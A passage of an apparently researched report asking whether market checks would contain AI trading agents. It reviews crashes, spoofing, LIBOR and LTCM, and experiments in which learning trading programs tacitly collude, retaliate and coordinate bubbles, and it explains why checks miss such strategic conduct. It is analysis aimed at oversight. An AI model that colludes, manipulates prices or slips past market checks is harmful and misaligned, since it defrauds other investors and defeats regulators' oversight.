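Here *k* is the fraction by which the price falls for each dollar sold, and *ρ* is the forced selling that a fall sets off, divided by the size of the fall. In the first half-hour of the crash, $100 million of forced selling lowered the price by about 0.33%, which forced another $19.5 million of sales, so λ was about 0.195. Each round was about a fifth as large as the one before, and the rounds together came to 1/(1 − 0.195), or about 1.24 times the first. If λ had reached 1, the rounds would not have shrunk.

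So the forced sales did not trigger many more, at least within Hyperliquid, and 88% of them came in that first half-hour. But a check helped keep λ low, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that simple programs stop quickly on their own. Hyperliquid's backstop vault takes over failing positions directly, so they never reach the order book. It absorbed 63% of the forced selling after the crash began, and $576 million out of $641 million in the worst minute.

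A rough calculation puts λ at about 0.5 if those positions had gone to the market too and each dollar had moved the price by the same amount. λ would then have reached 1 if each dollar's effect on the price had doubled. In the next 50 minutes, after many buyers had left, that effect was about six times as large as in the first half-hour. The backstop may therefore have prevented a much worse spiral. Garcia Seuma also warns that the study covers only one exchange, while a forced sale on one can lower prices on all of them and set off liquidations elsewhere.

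The crash liquidated more than $19 billion of leveraged positions across all exchanges within 24 hours, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). BIS's *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (2026) treats $19 billion as a lower bound, because exchanges don't report every liquidation. It also describes the $19 billion as losses, but the figure is more likely to be the size of the positions. In the example above, liquidating a $10,000 position costs the trader only about $900.

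The BIS saw no material collapses afterwards. Binance had a short outage that kept customers from closing positions, and three tokens that traders used as collateral fell well below their normal value on its platform. Binance later announced $283 million in compensation. Jenna Wright, an executive at the trading company LMAX Group, called the crash a stress test that the market had broadly passed (Wright, in *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*). LMAX has an interest in that conclusion. It is still a fair description of the outcome, although outsiders could have missed serious damage because most large crypto firms publish no balance sheet.

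News started this crash, and liquidation programs about as simple as Power Peg then sold without regard to price. The market contained the damage without a trading halt, which again suggests that halts aren't essential. But deposits, the backstop and automatic deleveraging did much to limit the damage, which fits the robust-checks reading better.

### A $444 billion order at Citigroup

At large banks, missing checks are rare and weak ones are more common. Citigroup's London broker had several weak checks on 2 May 2022, when a trader there wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 companies' shares.

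Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, each investigated and published a *Final Notice* (2024). The trader had tried to check the order's size. But a data feed had failed, so the software used −1 as the price of the index and displayed a value of −58,000,000, which looked like the figure the trader expected. Other boxes on the same screen showed the true total.

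The software then produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible. Sixty-five of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The others were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all without scrolling down. A last window showed the order's remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Order the trader intended | $58 million |
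| Order the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | $7 billion |
| Sent to an execution algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks cancelled the order for any single share if it exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, but nothing limited the total value of the basket. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since 2013. By the time of the error it was set at $4 billion, which would have stopped the entire order. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when Covid-19 made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

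The staff monitoring for problems did no better. One team was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about oversized orders. While Citigroup's own orders were pushing prices down, staff on that desk phoned colleagues and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

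The trader noticed at 09:07 that the desk's position looked wrong, and cancelled the order at 09:10:30 after several attempts. By then the order had been trading for about 14 minutes in 13 countries. An index of European shares had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes, but the drop lasted only a few minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade. After discounts for settling, the FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, which together exceeded the trading loss.

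Hard blocks and suspensions stopped about 93% of the mistaken order by value, which supports the view that limits work without anyone having to understand what has gone wrong. But $189 billion still reached the execution algorithm, and the algorithm's slowness did much to limit what it sold. It had instructions to spread the sales over the rest of the day, so it sold about $100 million a minute. A program that sold as fast as it could would have done far more damage in 14 minutes. The slow pace was a kind of luck, because the trader had chosen that algorithm for ordinary reasons.

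For AI, the failure of the soft blocks matters more than the typing mistake. A warning that the user can dismiss protects against an error only if the user pays attention, and it doesn't stop a trader, human or AI, who wants the order to go through. Within two weeks, Citigroup made its controls less dependent on attention by adding a $4 billion limit on baskets and cutting the limit on single shares from $2 billion to $250 million. The PRA had been criticising the firm's trading controls since 2018, years before the error.

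### Halts that backfire

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in early January 2016. A 5% fall in a leading share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Once the first halt ended, investors who wanted to sell had good reason to do so quickly, before trading stopped again. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day less than half an hour after it opened. The authorities suspended the breaker that evening.

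*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, slowed prices in adjusting to news and contributed to volatility and speculation. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at shares that rose to their daily price ceiling during the collapse. On one measure, their prices' tendency to accelerate towards the ceiling was six times as strong when the index came within 3% of a halt. The study used only a small group of shares, but it suggests that the approaching halt made buyers as well as sellers hurry to trade.

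Individual investors do most of the trading in China, so the episode is better evidence about people than about algorithms. It is also weak evidence of whether markets contain failures by themselves, because state-backed funds had bought shares heavily the previous summer to support prices.

In the United States, trading halts caused a different problem on 24 August 2015. After a sharp fall at the opening, exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds more than 1,000 times. Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single one. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They could not do this safely while some of the holdings were not trading, or while another halt might leave them with only one of the two trades completed. The prices of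 some funds fell far below the value of the shares they owned.

The BIS compared that morning with the sterling crash and thought that halting trading in only some parts of a market may have made both worse. It also blamed technical problems at the opening of share trading, so the halts were at most part of the cause. The market-wide halt never triggered, and the worst prices did not last long. This counts as a contained failure, but the breakers for single shares did little to contain it.

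*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain how a market-wide halt can speed up a fall. Investors cannot adjust their positions during a halt, which is especially dangerous for those who have borrowed to buy shares, because bad news could ruin them before they can sell. As the market nears the threshold for a halt, they sell to reduce their borrowing. Their selling pushes the price closer to the threshold, which makes a halt more likely and gives others a reason to sell too. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model, volatility rises drastically and trading surges as the halt approaches.

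MIT Sloan explains that the model compares the same market with and without a breaker, so the difference is due to the breaker alone. An earlier version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), found that a breaker makes the market more likely to reach the price that triggers it. Whether a breaker helps or harms overall depends on how much of the trading is useful sharing of risk and how much is irrational speculation, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). Stopping speculation can leave investors better off.

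This mechanism is relevant to AI mainly because it requires strategic awareness. Investors in the model know where the threshold is and expect others to react to it, whereas Power Peg could do neither. If AI agents predicted halts better than people do, they might strengthen the magnet effect even if each was only trying to avoid getting stuck in a position.

The best opposing evidence is probably the World Federation of Exchanges' study of actual halts, which found that traders held back beforehand and trading was calmer afterwards. Chen and colleagues report that their data support the magnet effect. These findings are hard to reconcile, partly because a market close to a halt is already falling fast for other reasons, so heavy selling doesn't prove that the approaching halt caused it. The federation represents exchanges, which run the breakers, but its findings are about real traders,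 whereas Chen and colleagues' clean comparison comes only from a model.

Both effects are probably real, and the design of the halt affects which is stronger. The pause in the Flash Crash lasted five seconds, while China's second halt kept traders from trading until the next day and was set to trigger only two percentage points beyond the first. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering halts when volatility reaches a set level, and finds in theory that this would weaken the magnet effect because traders would have no fixed price to race towards.

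### What else limited the damage

Markets often recover from a sudden plunge without a general trading halt. On 24 August 2015 the New Zealand dollar fell about 10% against the yen in two minutes and recovered fully within 35 minutes. In January 2016 the South African rand fell about 8% in ten minutes and regained three-quarters of the loss within four hours. The BIS could not identify anything that clearly stabilised either currency.

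The most likely explanation for the rebound is that buyers were looking for bargains. Someone who bought pounds at $1.15 during the sterling crash could have sold them at $1.20 within a minute, for a profit of more than 4%. Bargain hunters buy only when they believe the price is wrong. That was fairly easy to believe about sterling, because no news that night could justify a 9% fall. If the sellers were AI agents that might have noticed something important, buyers could reasonably wait much longer.

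Simple programs also run out of things to sell. A stop-loss order sells once, and a liquidation program stops when it has closed the positions that are short of collateral. A strategic system could sell, wait for the price to recover and sell again. This source of containment therefore comes from the simplicity of the algorithms and might disappear if strategic systems replaced them.

The damage from a crash also depends on the size of the market and the source of its borrowed money. The BIS compared the crypto crash with the 2021 failure of Archegos, an investment firm, which led to about $20 billion of losses, half of them at a handful of banks that had traded with it. In the crypto crash, traders' deposits and the exchanges' own arrangements seem to have absorbed most of the damage. Crypto is still small compared with the markets for shares and bonds, although the BIS says that little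 is known about how the institutional investors who lost money are linked to the core of the financial system. A similar crash would be more dangerous if banks had lent heavily to the traders who lost money.

Most brief failures by simple algorithms therefore seem to stay contained without trading halts, which favours the simple-algorithms reading for halts. The evidence that they would stay contained without capital, deposits or hard limits on orders is much weaker, because none of these markets went without them. Sterling dealers had their own risk limits, crypto traders had posted collateral, and Citigroup's hard blocks cancelled more than half of its mistaken order before it left the bank.

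## Failures driven by people who planned or traded across firms

People have already planned around financial checks, and some used trading programs to carry out strategies they had devised themselves. Other people weren't trying to evade the checks, but their firms held much the same positions as many others, so trouble at one firm hurt the rest. These cases give some idea of how well the checks work against abilities that older algorithms lacked.

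### Navinder Sarao's cancelled orders

Spoofing means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead others and move the price. Traders in the E-mini, the share-index future at the centre of the Flash Crash, can see how many contracts are on offer at the ten best prices on each side. A large number of sell orders suggests the price is about to fall, and many trading programs act on that signal.

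Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from his bedroom in his parents' London house. According to an FBI agent's sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint* (LaBerta, 2015), he asked in June 2009 for software that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. The program he got placed several large sell orders at once, usually three or four price steps above the lowest offer. It moved them whenever the market moved, so other traders could see the orders but almost never trade with them. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) analyses 12 sample days, on which these orders averaged 504 contracts, compared with 7 for other traders' orders. Sarao cancelled over 99% of the program's orders.

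While the program was on, he typically sold contracts and bought them back slightly cheaper. After switching it off, he bought and then sold as the price recovered. On 4 May 2010 he went through this cycle 31 times and made $876,823.

The automatic checks had little basis for blocking Sarao's orders. One set that day consisted of four orders for 600 contracts each, with each order worth about $35 million, and the exchange accepted them. The nearest was less than 0.1% from the market price, close enough to pass a filter for badly priced orders. Margin requirements did not stop him either, because an order that never trades creates no position, and he usually ended the day with none.

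CME contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened. A year later it told his broker about 1,613 error messages in five minutes, apparently caused by other traders trying to trade with orders he had already cancelled. The broker, which could see that he was using an automated program, passed on the warning that such conduct was "not allowed". Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders do all day. In July 2010 he told Eurex, a German exchange, that he entered and deleted every order by hand. Unlike Power Peg, which stopped when a check caught it, Sarao made up an excuse and carried on, which shows strategic awareness.

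The official investigation of the Flash Crash missed him as well. Andrei Kirilenko, one of its authors, told Bloomberg that it relied mainly on completed trades, which left out the orders Sarao had cancelled. A whistleblower who had studied the crash reported Sarao's conduct to the authorities, and British police arrested him in April 2015, almost six years after he had commissioned the program. City A.M.'s *Why the "flash crash" whistleblower is in line for millions* explains that the CFTC pays such informants 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects. This scheme, the check that finally worked, did not exist when Sarao started. The US government created it in response to the financial crisis.

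Sarao's part in the Flash Crash is still in dispute. From 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, his program kept 3,000 to 3,600 contracts on offer, between 20% and 29% of all sell orders in the order book. The US authorities say this helped create the shortage of buyers. In his 2016 settlement with the CFTC, he admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including 6 May.

In *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2016), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin examined the orders as well as the trades and thought it "highly unlikely" that Navinder Sarao could have caused the crash. They found that large orders several steps away from the best price had almost no effect on later prices, and that the mutual fund company's huge sale in a nervous market was enough to explain the crash. They could not rule out that some programs had reacted to Sarao's orders and frightened other traders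 away.

Sarao probably made a fragile market slightly worse, but the timing also counts against giving him a leading role. He switched the program off a minute or two before the steepest fall, though he kept placing and cancelling smaller orders by hand. His admission is weak evidence about the cause of the crash, because a defendant who is settling a case may accept claims he can't check. The study by Kirilenko and colleagues can't resolve the question either, because it too used records of completed trades.

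However much he contributed to the plunge, the exchange's five-second pause interrupted it at a time when nobody was investigating him. The automatic checks did not detect the manipulation, but they limited one of its possible consequences.

### LIBOR and the honest outlier

LIBOR was a set of benchmark interest rates. Each day, a panel of large banks reported what it would cost them to borrow from other banks without collateral, and an industry association calculated the rates from their answers. According to the CFTC (2012), swaps (contracts to exchange interest payments) worth about $350 trillion and loans worth $10 trillion depended on LIBOR.

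From at least mid-2005, traders at Barclays asked the colleagues who submitted the bank's rates to raise or lower them to suit the traders' positions. One submitter replied "always happy to help". Some of the traders also worked with traders at other banks to influence Euribor, a similar benchmark for the euro. Barclays' borrowing costs were rising and newspapers had begun to ask why, so from August 2007 senior managers also told staff to submit falsely low rates so that the bank would not look weak.

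A trading halt or an order limit could not have caught this, because the false numbers were not orders and did not make prices jump. A filter for unusual submissions might have made things worse. Barclays believed that the other banks' rates were too low, and its managers told staff to stop "sticking its head above the parapet". If they were right about the other banks, the filter would have flagged the most honest bank on the panel and passed the false rates because they looked alike. Checks that compare one firm with its peers depend on most of the peers behaving properly.

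The fraud was not especially well hidden. Each bank's submission was public. Fortune's *Barclays settles allegations that it manipulated key lending rates* (2012) reports that Barclays' chief strategist said on television in late 2008 that he thought the reported rates were made up. A senior submitter at the bank complained to his supervisor that the rates were not honest, but submitted them anyway. Barclays settled in June 2012, about seven years after the conduct began, and paid $200 million to the CFTC, $160 million to the US Justice Department and £59.5 million to Britain's Financial Services Authority.

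Nobody knows how much the false rates cost. A shift of a hundredth of a percentage point on $350 trillion of swaps would move $35 billion a year from one side of the contracts to the other, but many firms were on both sides and would have lost little overall. In Treasury & Risk's *Barclays settles Libor probes* (2012), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton stressed that the order did not state that the attempts had succeeded.

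The LIBOR manipulation fits badly into a definition of containment designed for crashes. It did not endanger a bank or require a rescue, but it falsified rates that many contracts depended on for years, so the harm was neither brief nor confined to one firm.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), the hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, did not deceive anyone in this way. In much of its trading, it looked for pairs of similar investments with different prices, bought the cheaper one, sold the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. The gaps were small, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the trades worthwhile.

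*Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) puts the fund's assets at over $125 billion at the end of August 1998. That was 26 times the $4.8 billion of capital it had in January, but 54 times the $2.3 billion it had left by the end of August. A further loss of less than 2% on its assets would have wiped out its remaining capital.

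LTCM held positions in many countries, but most of them were the same bet, that the gaps in yield between safe and risky investments would narrow. When Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts on 17 August, investors around the world rushed into safe assets and the gaps widened at the same time. Other firms had used similar risk models and lost money too. LTCM could not sell without pushing prices further against itself and the banks that had lent to it.

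No law limited how much a hedge fund could borrow, so the main check was the collateral that its lenders demanded. Lenders generally collected enough to cover losses that had already happened, but many did not ask for more to cover future losses, because they were competing for hedge funds' business and LTCM's partners had excellent reputations. This is a serious weakness in a check that otherwise seems hard to outwit. Unlike a clearing house, which sets one margin rule for everybody, a private lender can negotiate and gives better terms to a borrower with a brilliant record, which might include a successful AI trader.

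Each lender also saw only its own dealings with the fund. In *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), the General Accounting Office, which audited the US government for Congress, found a similar gap among regulators. They watched individual firms and markets but failed to deal with the links between industries.

In September the lenders all asked for as much collateral as they could get, which drained the fund's cash. By Monday 21 September, it could have defaulted as soon as Wednesday. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York gave the main lenders a place to meet and encouraged them to find the least disruptive solution. On the evening of the 23rd, after a rival offer fell through, 14 firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. They agreed only once they were convinced that the alternative was default.

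This rescue used no public money, and LTCM's owners took heavy losses, so the crisis counts as contained. But LTCM came within days of failing, and the rescue depended on a group of lenders small enough to negotiate in one place.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, hedge funds that used mathematical models to pick shares suffered unprecedented losses, although none of their programs had malfunctioned. Many funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought shares they expected to do well and sold short an equal value of shares they expected to do badly.

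Suppose such a fund has $100 million of investors' money, $400 million of shares bought and $400 million sold short. Another fund with the same holdings has to close its positions quickly. Its sales push the shares that both funds own down by 2%, and its purchases push the shares that both have sold short up by 2%. The first fund hasn't traded, but it loses $8 million on each side, or 16% of its investors' money in all. Its own risk limits may then force it to close positions too, which causes losses at other funds with the same holdings.

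Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that a large fund or trading desk had to sell because of a margin call or a decision to cut risk, perhaps after losses in unrelated markets. Other funds' stop-loss rules then spread the selling, and the strategies rebounded sharply on 10 August. Their follow-up paper dates a first burst of selling to 45 minutes on the morning of 1 August and a longer one to 6 August. From 8 August, they find, market makers also withdrew some of their money. They inferred all this largely from simulated trading strategies, so who sold first remains a guess.

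The market-wide trading halts did not trigger, because funds that sell one group of shares and buy back another need not move an index much. Margin calls and risk limits did take effect, and they spread losses from one fund to the next. The episode fits poorly with the explanation that the algorithms were simple, since fairly simple programs at many institutions did lose money together, yet the damage stopped short of a financial crisis that week. The larger crisis then beginning had other causes.

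### Slow checks and fast ones

The table compares what the automatic checks did in each case with what ended it.

| Case | Automatic checks | What ended it | Time taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarao | Accepted his orders; a pause interrupted the crash of 6 May 2010 | A whistleblower, then prosecution | Almost 6 years | Up to about $40 million, his total E-mini profit |
| LIBOR at Barclays | None applied | Public doubts, then investigation | About 7 years | Unknown |
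| LTCM | Collateral calls drained its cash | A private rescue, with the New York Fed's help | 5 weeks from Russia's default | $3.6 billion of new capital and most of the owners' stake |
| Quantitative funds | Margin calls and stop-loss rules spread the selling | A rebound in prices | About 10 days | Heavy losses at many funds |

Automatic checks mostly failed to detect the planning, and in the last two cases they also added to the pressure. They can limit a large price move, as the pause did in the Flash Crash, but Sarao and the LIBOR submitters profited from price changes much too small to trigger any check.

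The slower checks have a better record, but "contain" overstates what some of them achieved. Prosecutors ended Sarao's scheme only after he had traded on more than 800 days. That delay was tolerable because one man working from a bedroom could do only limited harm in a day. Two hundred copies of an AI agent could do 800 days' worth of trading in four days, although they would compete with one another and might attract attention sooner. Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, make the related point that linked markets spread trouble quickly, while lobbying, politics and court challenges slow down regulation.

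In the crisis of 2008, the potential private rescuers were in trouble themselves. Many large banks had borrowed heavily to hold investments tied to American mortgages, and when these lost value together, too few healthy firms remained to organise another rescue like that of LTCM. In October 2008 Congress authorised up to $700 billion of public money, on top of the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. The President's Working Group had warned nine years earlier that some banks and securities firms were larger and more highly leveraged than hedge funds, and that even painful lessons fade with time. Public money prevented a worse collapse, but if a public rescue counted as a successful check, almost any disaster that a government could pay for would count as contained.

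Sarao's case is the most useful of these for choosing between the two readings, because he was a strategic trader in a market with fairly strong checks. It is also hard to classify. If it counts as contained, because the financial system survived, it supports the robust-checks reading only slightly. If it counts as uncontained, because many traders lost money over several years, it supports the simple-algorithms reading much more strongly. The list of known schemes also leaves out anyone who was never caught, which makes investigation look more reliable than it is.

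### Would deterrence work on AI agents?

The threat of punishment may prevent many schemes, which then never appear in any record. How much of that protection would apply to AI depends on who fears the punishment and what prosecutors have to prove.

Hedgeweek's *US Federal Court orders Sarao to pay over USD38m for price manipulation* reports that Sarao was ordered to pay a $25.7 million penalty and hand back $12.9 million of profits. The total, $38.6 million, is slightly less than the roughly $40 million he made trading E-minis. Not all of the $40 million came from spoofing, but a trader who cared only about money would have had little reason to stop even if he had been certain of getting caught. With a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the sanctions would have had to exceed $160 million to deter him.

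People also fear prison, disgrace and the loss of a career. Sarao received a permanent trading ban and spent four months in jail. A judge later added a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). An agent that maximises profit fears none of these, though its owner does.

The evidence that punishment deters even people is mixed. The CFTC (2015) found that Barclays tried to manipulate another benchmark, for swap rates, until June 2012, the month it settled the LIBOR case. By 2015 the bank had paid the CFTC $715 million over three sets of benchmarks. Bloomberg's *U.S. Recommends No Jail Time for Flash Crash Trader* reported that the Justice Department argued more jail time for Sarao would not deter other traders. However, the department was asking for leniency towards an unusually helpful defendant.

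Sarao's help to investigators may have done more good than a long prison sentence would have. He taught them how to recognise spoofing, and they reprogrammed their detection software with what he told them. More than a dozen people had since faced spoofing charges, according to Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*. Any given penalty deters a person or an owner of AI agents more when detection is more likely.

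American law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) points out that the CFTC's guidance excludes merely reckless trading, so an AI agent that learned to spoof by itself might not break the rule. Prosecutors had excellent evidence of Sarao's intent, including emails in which he asked for the cancelling function and videos of himself trading. A firm whose agent learned spoofing by trial and error might have no such emails. The firm might also prefer not to check what its agent is doing, since an owner who discovers spoofing and lets it continue is easier to prosecute than one who never checked.

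Lawmakers could reduce that incentive by making owners responsible for what their agents do, regardless of intent. The market access rule already works somewhat like this, since regulators could punish Knight under it for lacking controls without proving that anyone meant to flood the market. The paper on spoofing proposes a milder first step, written best practices for avoiding it.

Investigators could also rerun an AI agent's trading day, if the owner had kept the version that was trading. They could run a saved copy through the same day a thousand times, changing the prices slightly each time, to see whether it would cancel the same orders again. They had no way to repeat the market of 4 May 2010 for Sarao and test him like this.

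## Whether AI traders learn to plan, collude and deceive

Navinder Sarao thought of his scheme before anyone wrote the program that carried it out. An AI trader would be more worrying if it could find such a scheme on its own when its owner had asked only for profit. Economists have looked for this in simulated markets, using programs that learn by trial and error. Other researchers have tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will deceive the people they work for.

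### How a program learns to trade

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding actions that turn out well. For a trading program, the reward is usually profit. Nobody tells the program which trades to make, and it doesn't need a theory of how the market works.

Q-learning is one of the simplest versions. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it might face and a column for each action it could take. Each cell contains a score, which estimates the total profit from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every trade, the program updates one cell:

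new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit just made + *ρ* × best score in the next situation)

The number *α* sets the weight given to the latest result, and *ρ* sets the weight given to future profit. Suppose *α* is 0.01, *ρ* is 0.95, the old score is 100, the trade makes 20, and the best score in the next situation is also 100. The latest result is then worth 20 + 0.95 × 100 = 115, and the score rises by 1% of the difference, to 100.15.

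The last term lets the program learn something like patience, because an action that makes little money now can still get a high score if it usually leads to a profitable situation. The program also has to try actions that look bad, in case its scores are wrong. It starts by acting almost entirely at random and slowly shifts to choosing the action with the highest score.

### Two speculators who never communicate

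In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs using Q-learning could collude without communicating. In their simulated market, two speculators trade a new asset each round, and only they know what it is worth. Some of the other investors buy and sell at random. The rest buy when the price is below the asset's long-run average value and sell when it is above. A market maker sees the total orders and sets the price.

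The speculators can profit from what they know, but trading on it moves the price against them. Suppose an asset is normally worth $100, both speculators know that today it is worth $112, and each share they buy raises the price by one cent. The table applies the paper's formulas to this example.

| Shares each speculator buys | Price | Profit for each | Gap between price and true value |
|---|---|---|---|
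| 400 (competition) | $108 | $1,600 | $4 |
| 350 | $107 | $1,750 | $5 |
| 300 (perfect cartel) | $106 | $1,800 | $6 |

The economists then replaced both speculators with Q-learning programs. Each program received the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, and could choose from 15 order sizes, so its table had 46,500 cells. It received no information about its rival. The economists ran 1,000 sessions, each lasting until neither program had changed its strategy for a million consecutive rounds.

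When there was little random trading, the programs' profits ended up about three-quarters of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, as in the middle row of the table. They earned about 10% more than competing speculators would have, and even a perfect cartel would have earned only 12.5% more.

Each speculator in the middle row has a reason to cheat. If one bought 425 shares while the other stayed at 350, it would earn $1,806 instead of $1,750, a gain of $56. But if cheating set off one round of full competition, the cheater would earn only $1,600 in that round, a loss of $150. Collusion can therefore last if each speculator reliably retaliates.

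### Retaliation and learned caution

The programs learned to retaliate without being told what retaliation was. Early in training, aggressive trading scored best because the other program was acting mostly at random. Once both traded aggressively, their profits shrank and those scores fell. Through occasional experiments, each program then learned that cautious trading was more profitable after a round in which the price had moved only moderately. Cautious trading led to another moderate move, so the pattern repeated. After a large move, aggressive trading still scored best, so a program that bought too much and moved the price faced aggressive trading in the next round.

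Dou and colleagues tested this by adding an unexpected order after training. The programs did not react when the order was 0.25% the size of their own. When it was between 2.5% and 15%, both traded more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts whatever the order's size. Neither program had cheated, but they could observe only the price, and the extra order had moved it far enough to trigger this response. The economists also trained programs that were not given the previous price. The extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that retaliation had sustained the collusion.

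With a lot of random trading, the price is a poor guide to what the other speculator did, and retaliation breaks down. The programs still made more than they would have by competing, because of a flaw in how they learned. Suppose a program buys heavily in a round when the random traders also buy heavily. The price jumps, the program loses a lot of money, and it gives heavy buying a very low score. It then avoids heavy buying, so the score is never corrected. If the random traders had sold, the program would have made an unusually large profit, bought heavily again and lowered its inflated score after seeing more typical results. So the program corrects for good luck much more than for bad luck. Luck affects large orders the most, so both programs learn to avoid them, and each profits because the other does too.

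The economists forced one program to place a larger order in this noisier market. That program made more money, the other lost some, and neither changed its behaviour afterwards. The economists call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". Cautious trading of this kind also appeared when few investors ignored the news, however much random trading there was.

More capable AI might weaken one of the two mechanisms and strengthen the other. A better learner might notice that larger orders are more profitable and start competing again, which would end the collusion that comes from excessive caution. It might also become better at retaliating. In the experiments, giving the programs a longer memory strengthened collusion based on retaliation and raised their profits. Dou and colleagues warn that a regulator who limited memory to prevent retaliation could worsen the learning flaw behind the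 excessive caution.

### Small orders and slow harm

In both cases, the programs colluded by trading less than competitors would. Position limits, price bands and margin stop traders from doing too much, so they would do little to prevent this kind of collusion. The simulated market has no halts or price limits, but adding them probably wouldn't change this result much.

Collusion imposes a lasting cost on other investors and makes prices less accurate. In the example, the gap between price and true value grows from $4 to $5. In the simulations, more collusion also meant less liquidity. With little random trading, the investors who ignored the news lost about 108 units of money per round, and each speculator gained about 54. Most of that loss came from the speculators' better information rather than from collusion. By the paper's formulas, two competing speculators would have taken about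 98 units from the same investors. Collusion on this scale resembles the LIBOR case more than a crash, since it could go on for years without putting any firm in danger.

Competition law is also poorly suited to it, because investigators look for communication or shared intent and these programs had neither. Fortune (2025) reported that the SEC was developing AI tools to detect anomalous trading. Those tools might flag a burst of retaliation, but a program that always trades a little too cautiously may not look anomalous. Investigators would have to estimate how it would have traded under competition.

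### Programs that build a bubble together

The programs in these experiments reacted to the previous round. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes later work in which the programs also have a planning module. The method, called coupled Q-learning, lets a program anticipate how its trades today will change the situations it faces later. The simulated market also contains investors who buy because the price has risen and sell because it has fallen, and arbitrageurs, who bet against wrong prices but have limited means.

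The speculators can make money in this market by buying together, letting the trend-followers push the price higher, and then selling together. They can also do the reverse and push the price too low. But a bubble is harder to coordinate than cautious trading. Suppose two speculators each buy 1,000 shares at an average of $102, and trend-followers then drive the price to $115. If the speculators sell together at an average of $108, each makes $6,000. If one sells first at $112, it makes $10,000 and leaves the other to sell at $104 for a profit of $2,000. Each therefore wants to sell first, which can ruin the plan. Retaliation is also weaker than before, because it is hard to punish a speculator who backs out before a large bubble forms.

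The programs solved the problem anyway, without communicating. They learned more complex rules that tied their trades to price movements, and when trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and profited from them. This made the market more fragile. The behavior is close to what Jonathan Hall imagined "Flo" might learn to do. It is the best experimental evidence that trading programs can plan over several steps and manipulate other traders.

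*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) proves that learning agents can amplify the effect of trend-followers on crypto exchanges where a formula sets the price. It builds on an older result that rational human speculators may do the same, so the danger does not depend on AI. A program may not need a partner to manipulate prices. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) shows how learning algorithms can exploit markets where a trader can profit from its own effect on prices.

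Dou mentions no trading halts, price limits or position limits in summarizing the planning model. If the programs faced none, the experiment combined strategic traders with weak checks, and we would expect trouble whether earlier failures were contained because the checks were robust or because the algorithms were simple. The result would then support the premise that AI can learn abilities that Power Peg lacked, but it would not show whether strong checks could contain a program with those abilities.

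Margin and position limits would probably help, because the speculators need large positions to start a bubble and the limits would make the scheme smaller or more expensive. Price bands look less useful, since a slow bubble could stay inside them. A halt during the fall might even favour the speculators, if they had already sold and the trend-followers had not. Researchers could test this by adding the checks to the simulation, but they would need to retrain the programs, which would otherwise have had no chance to learn about the checks.

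### Deception under pressure

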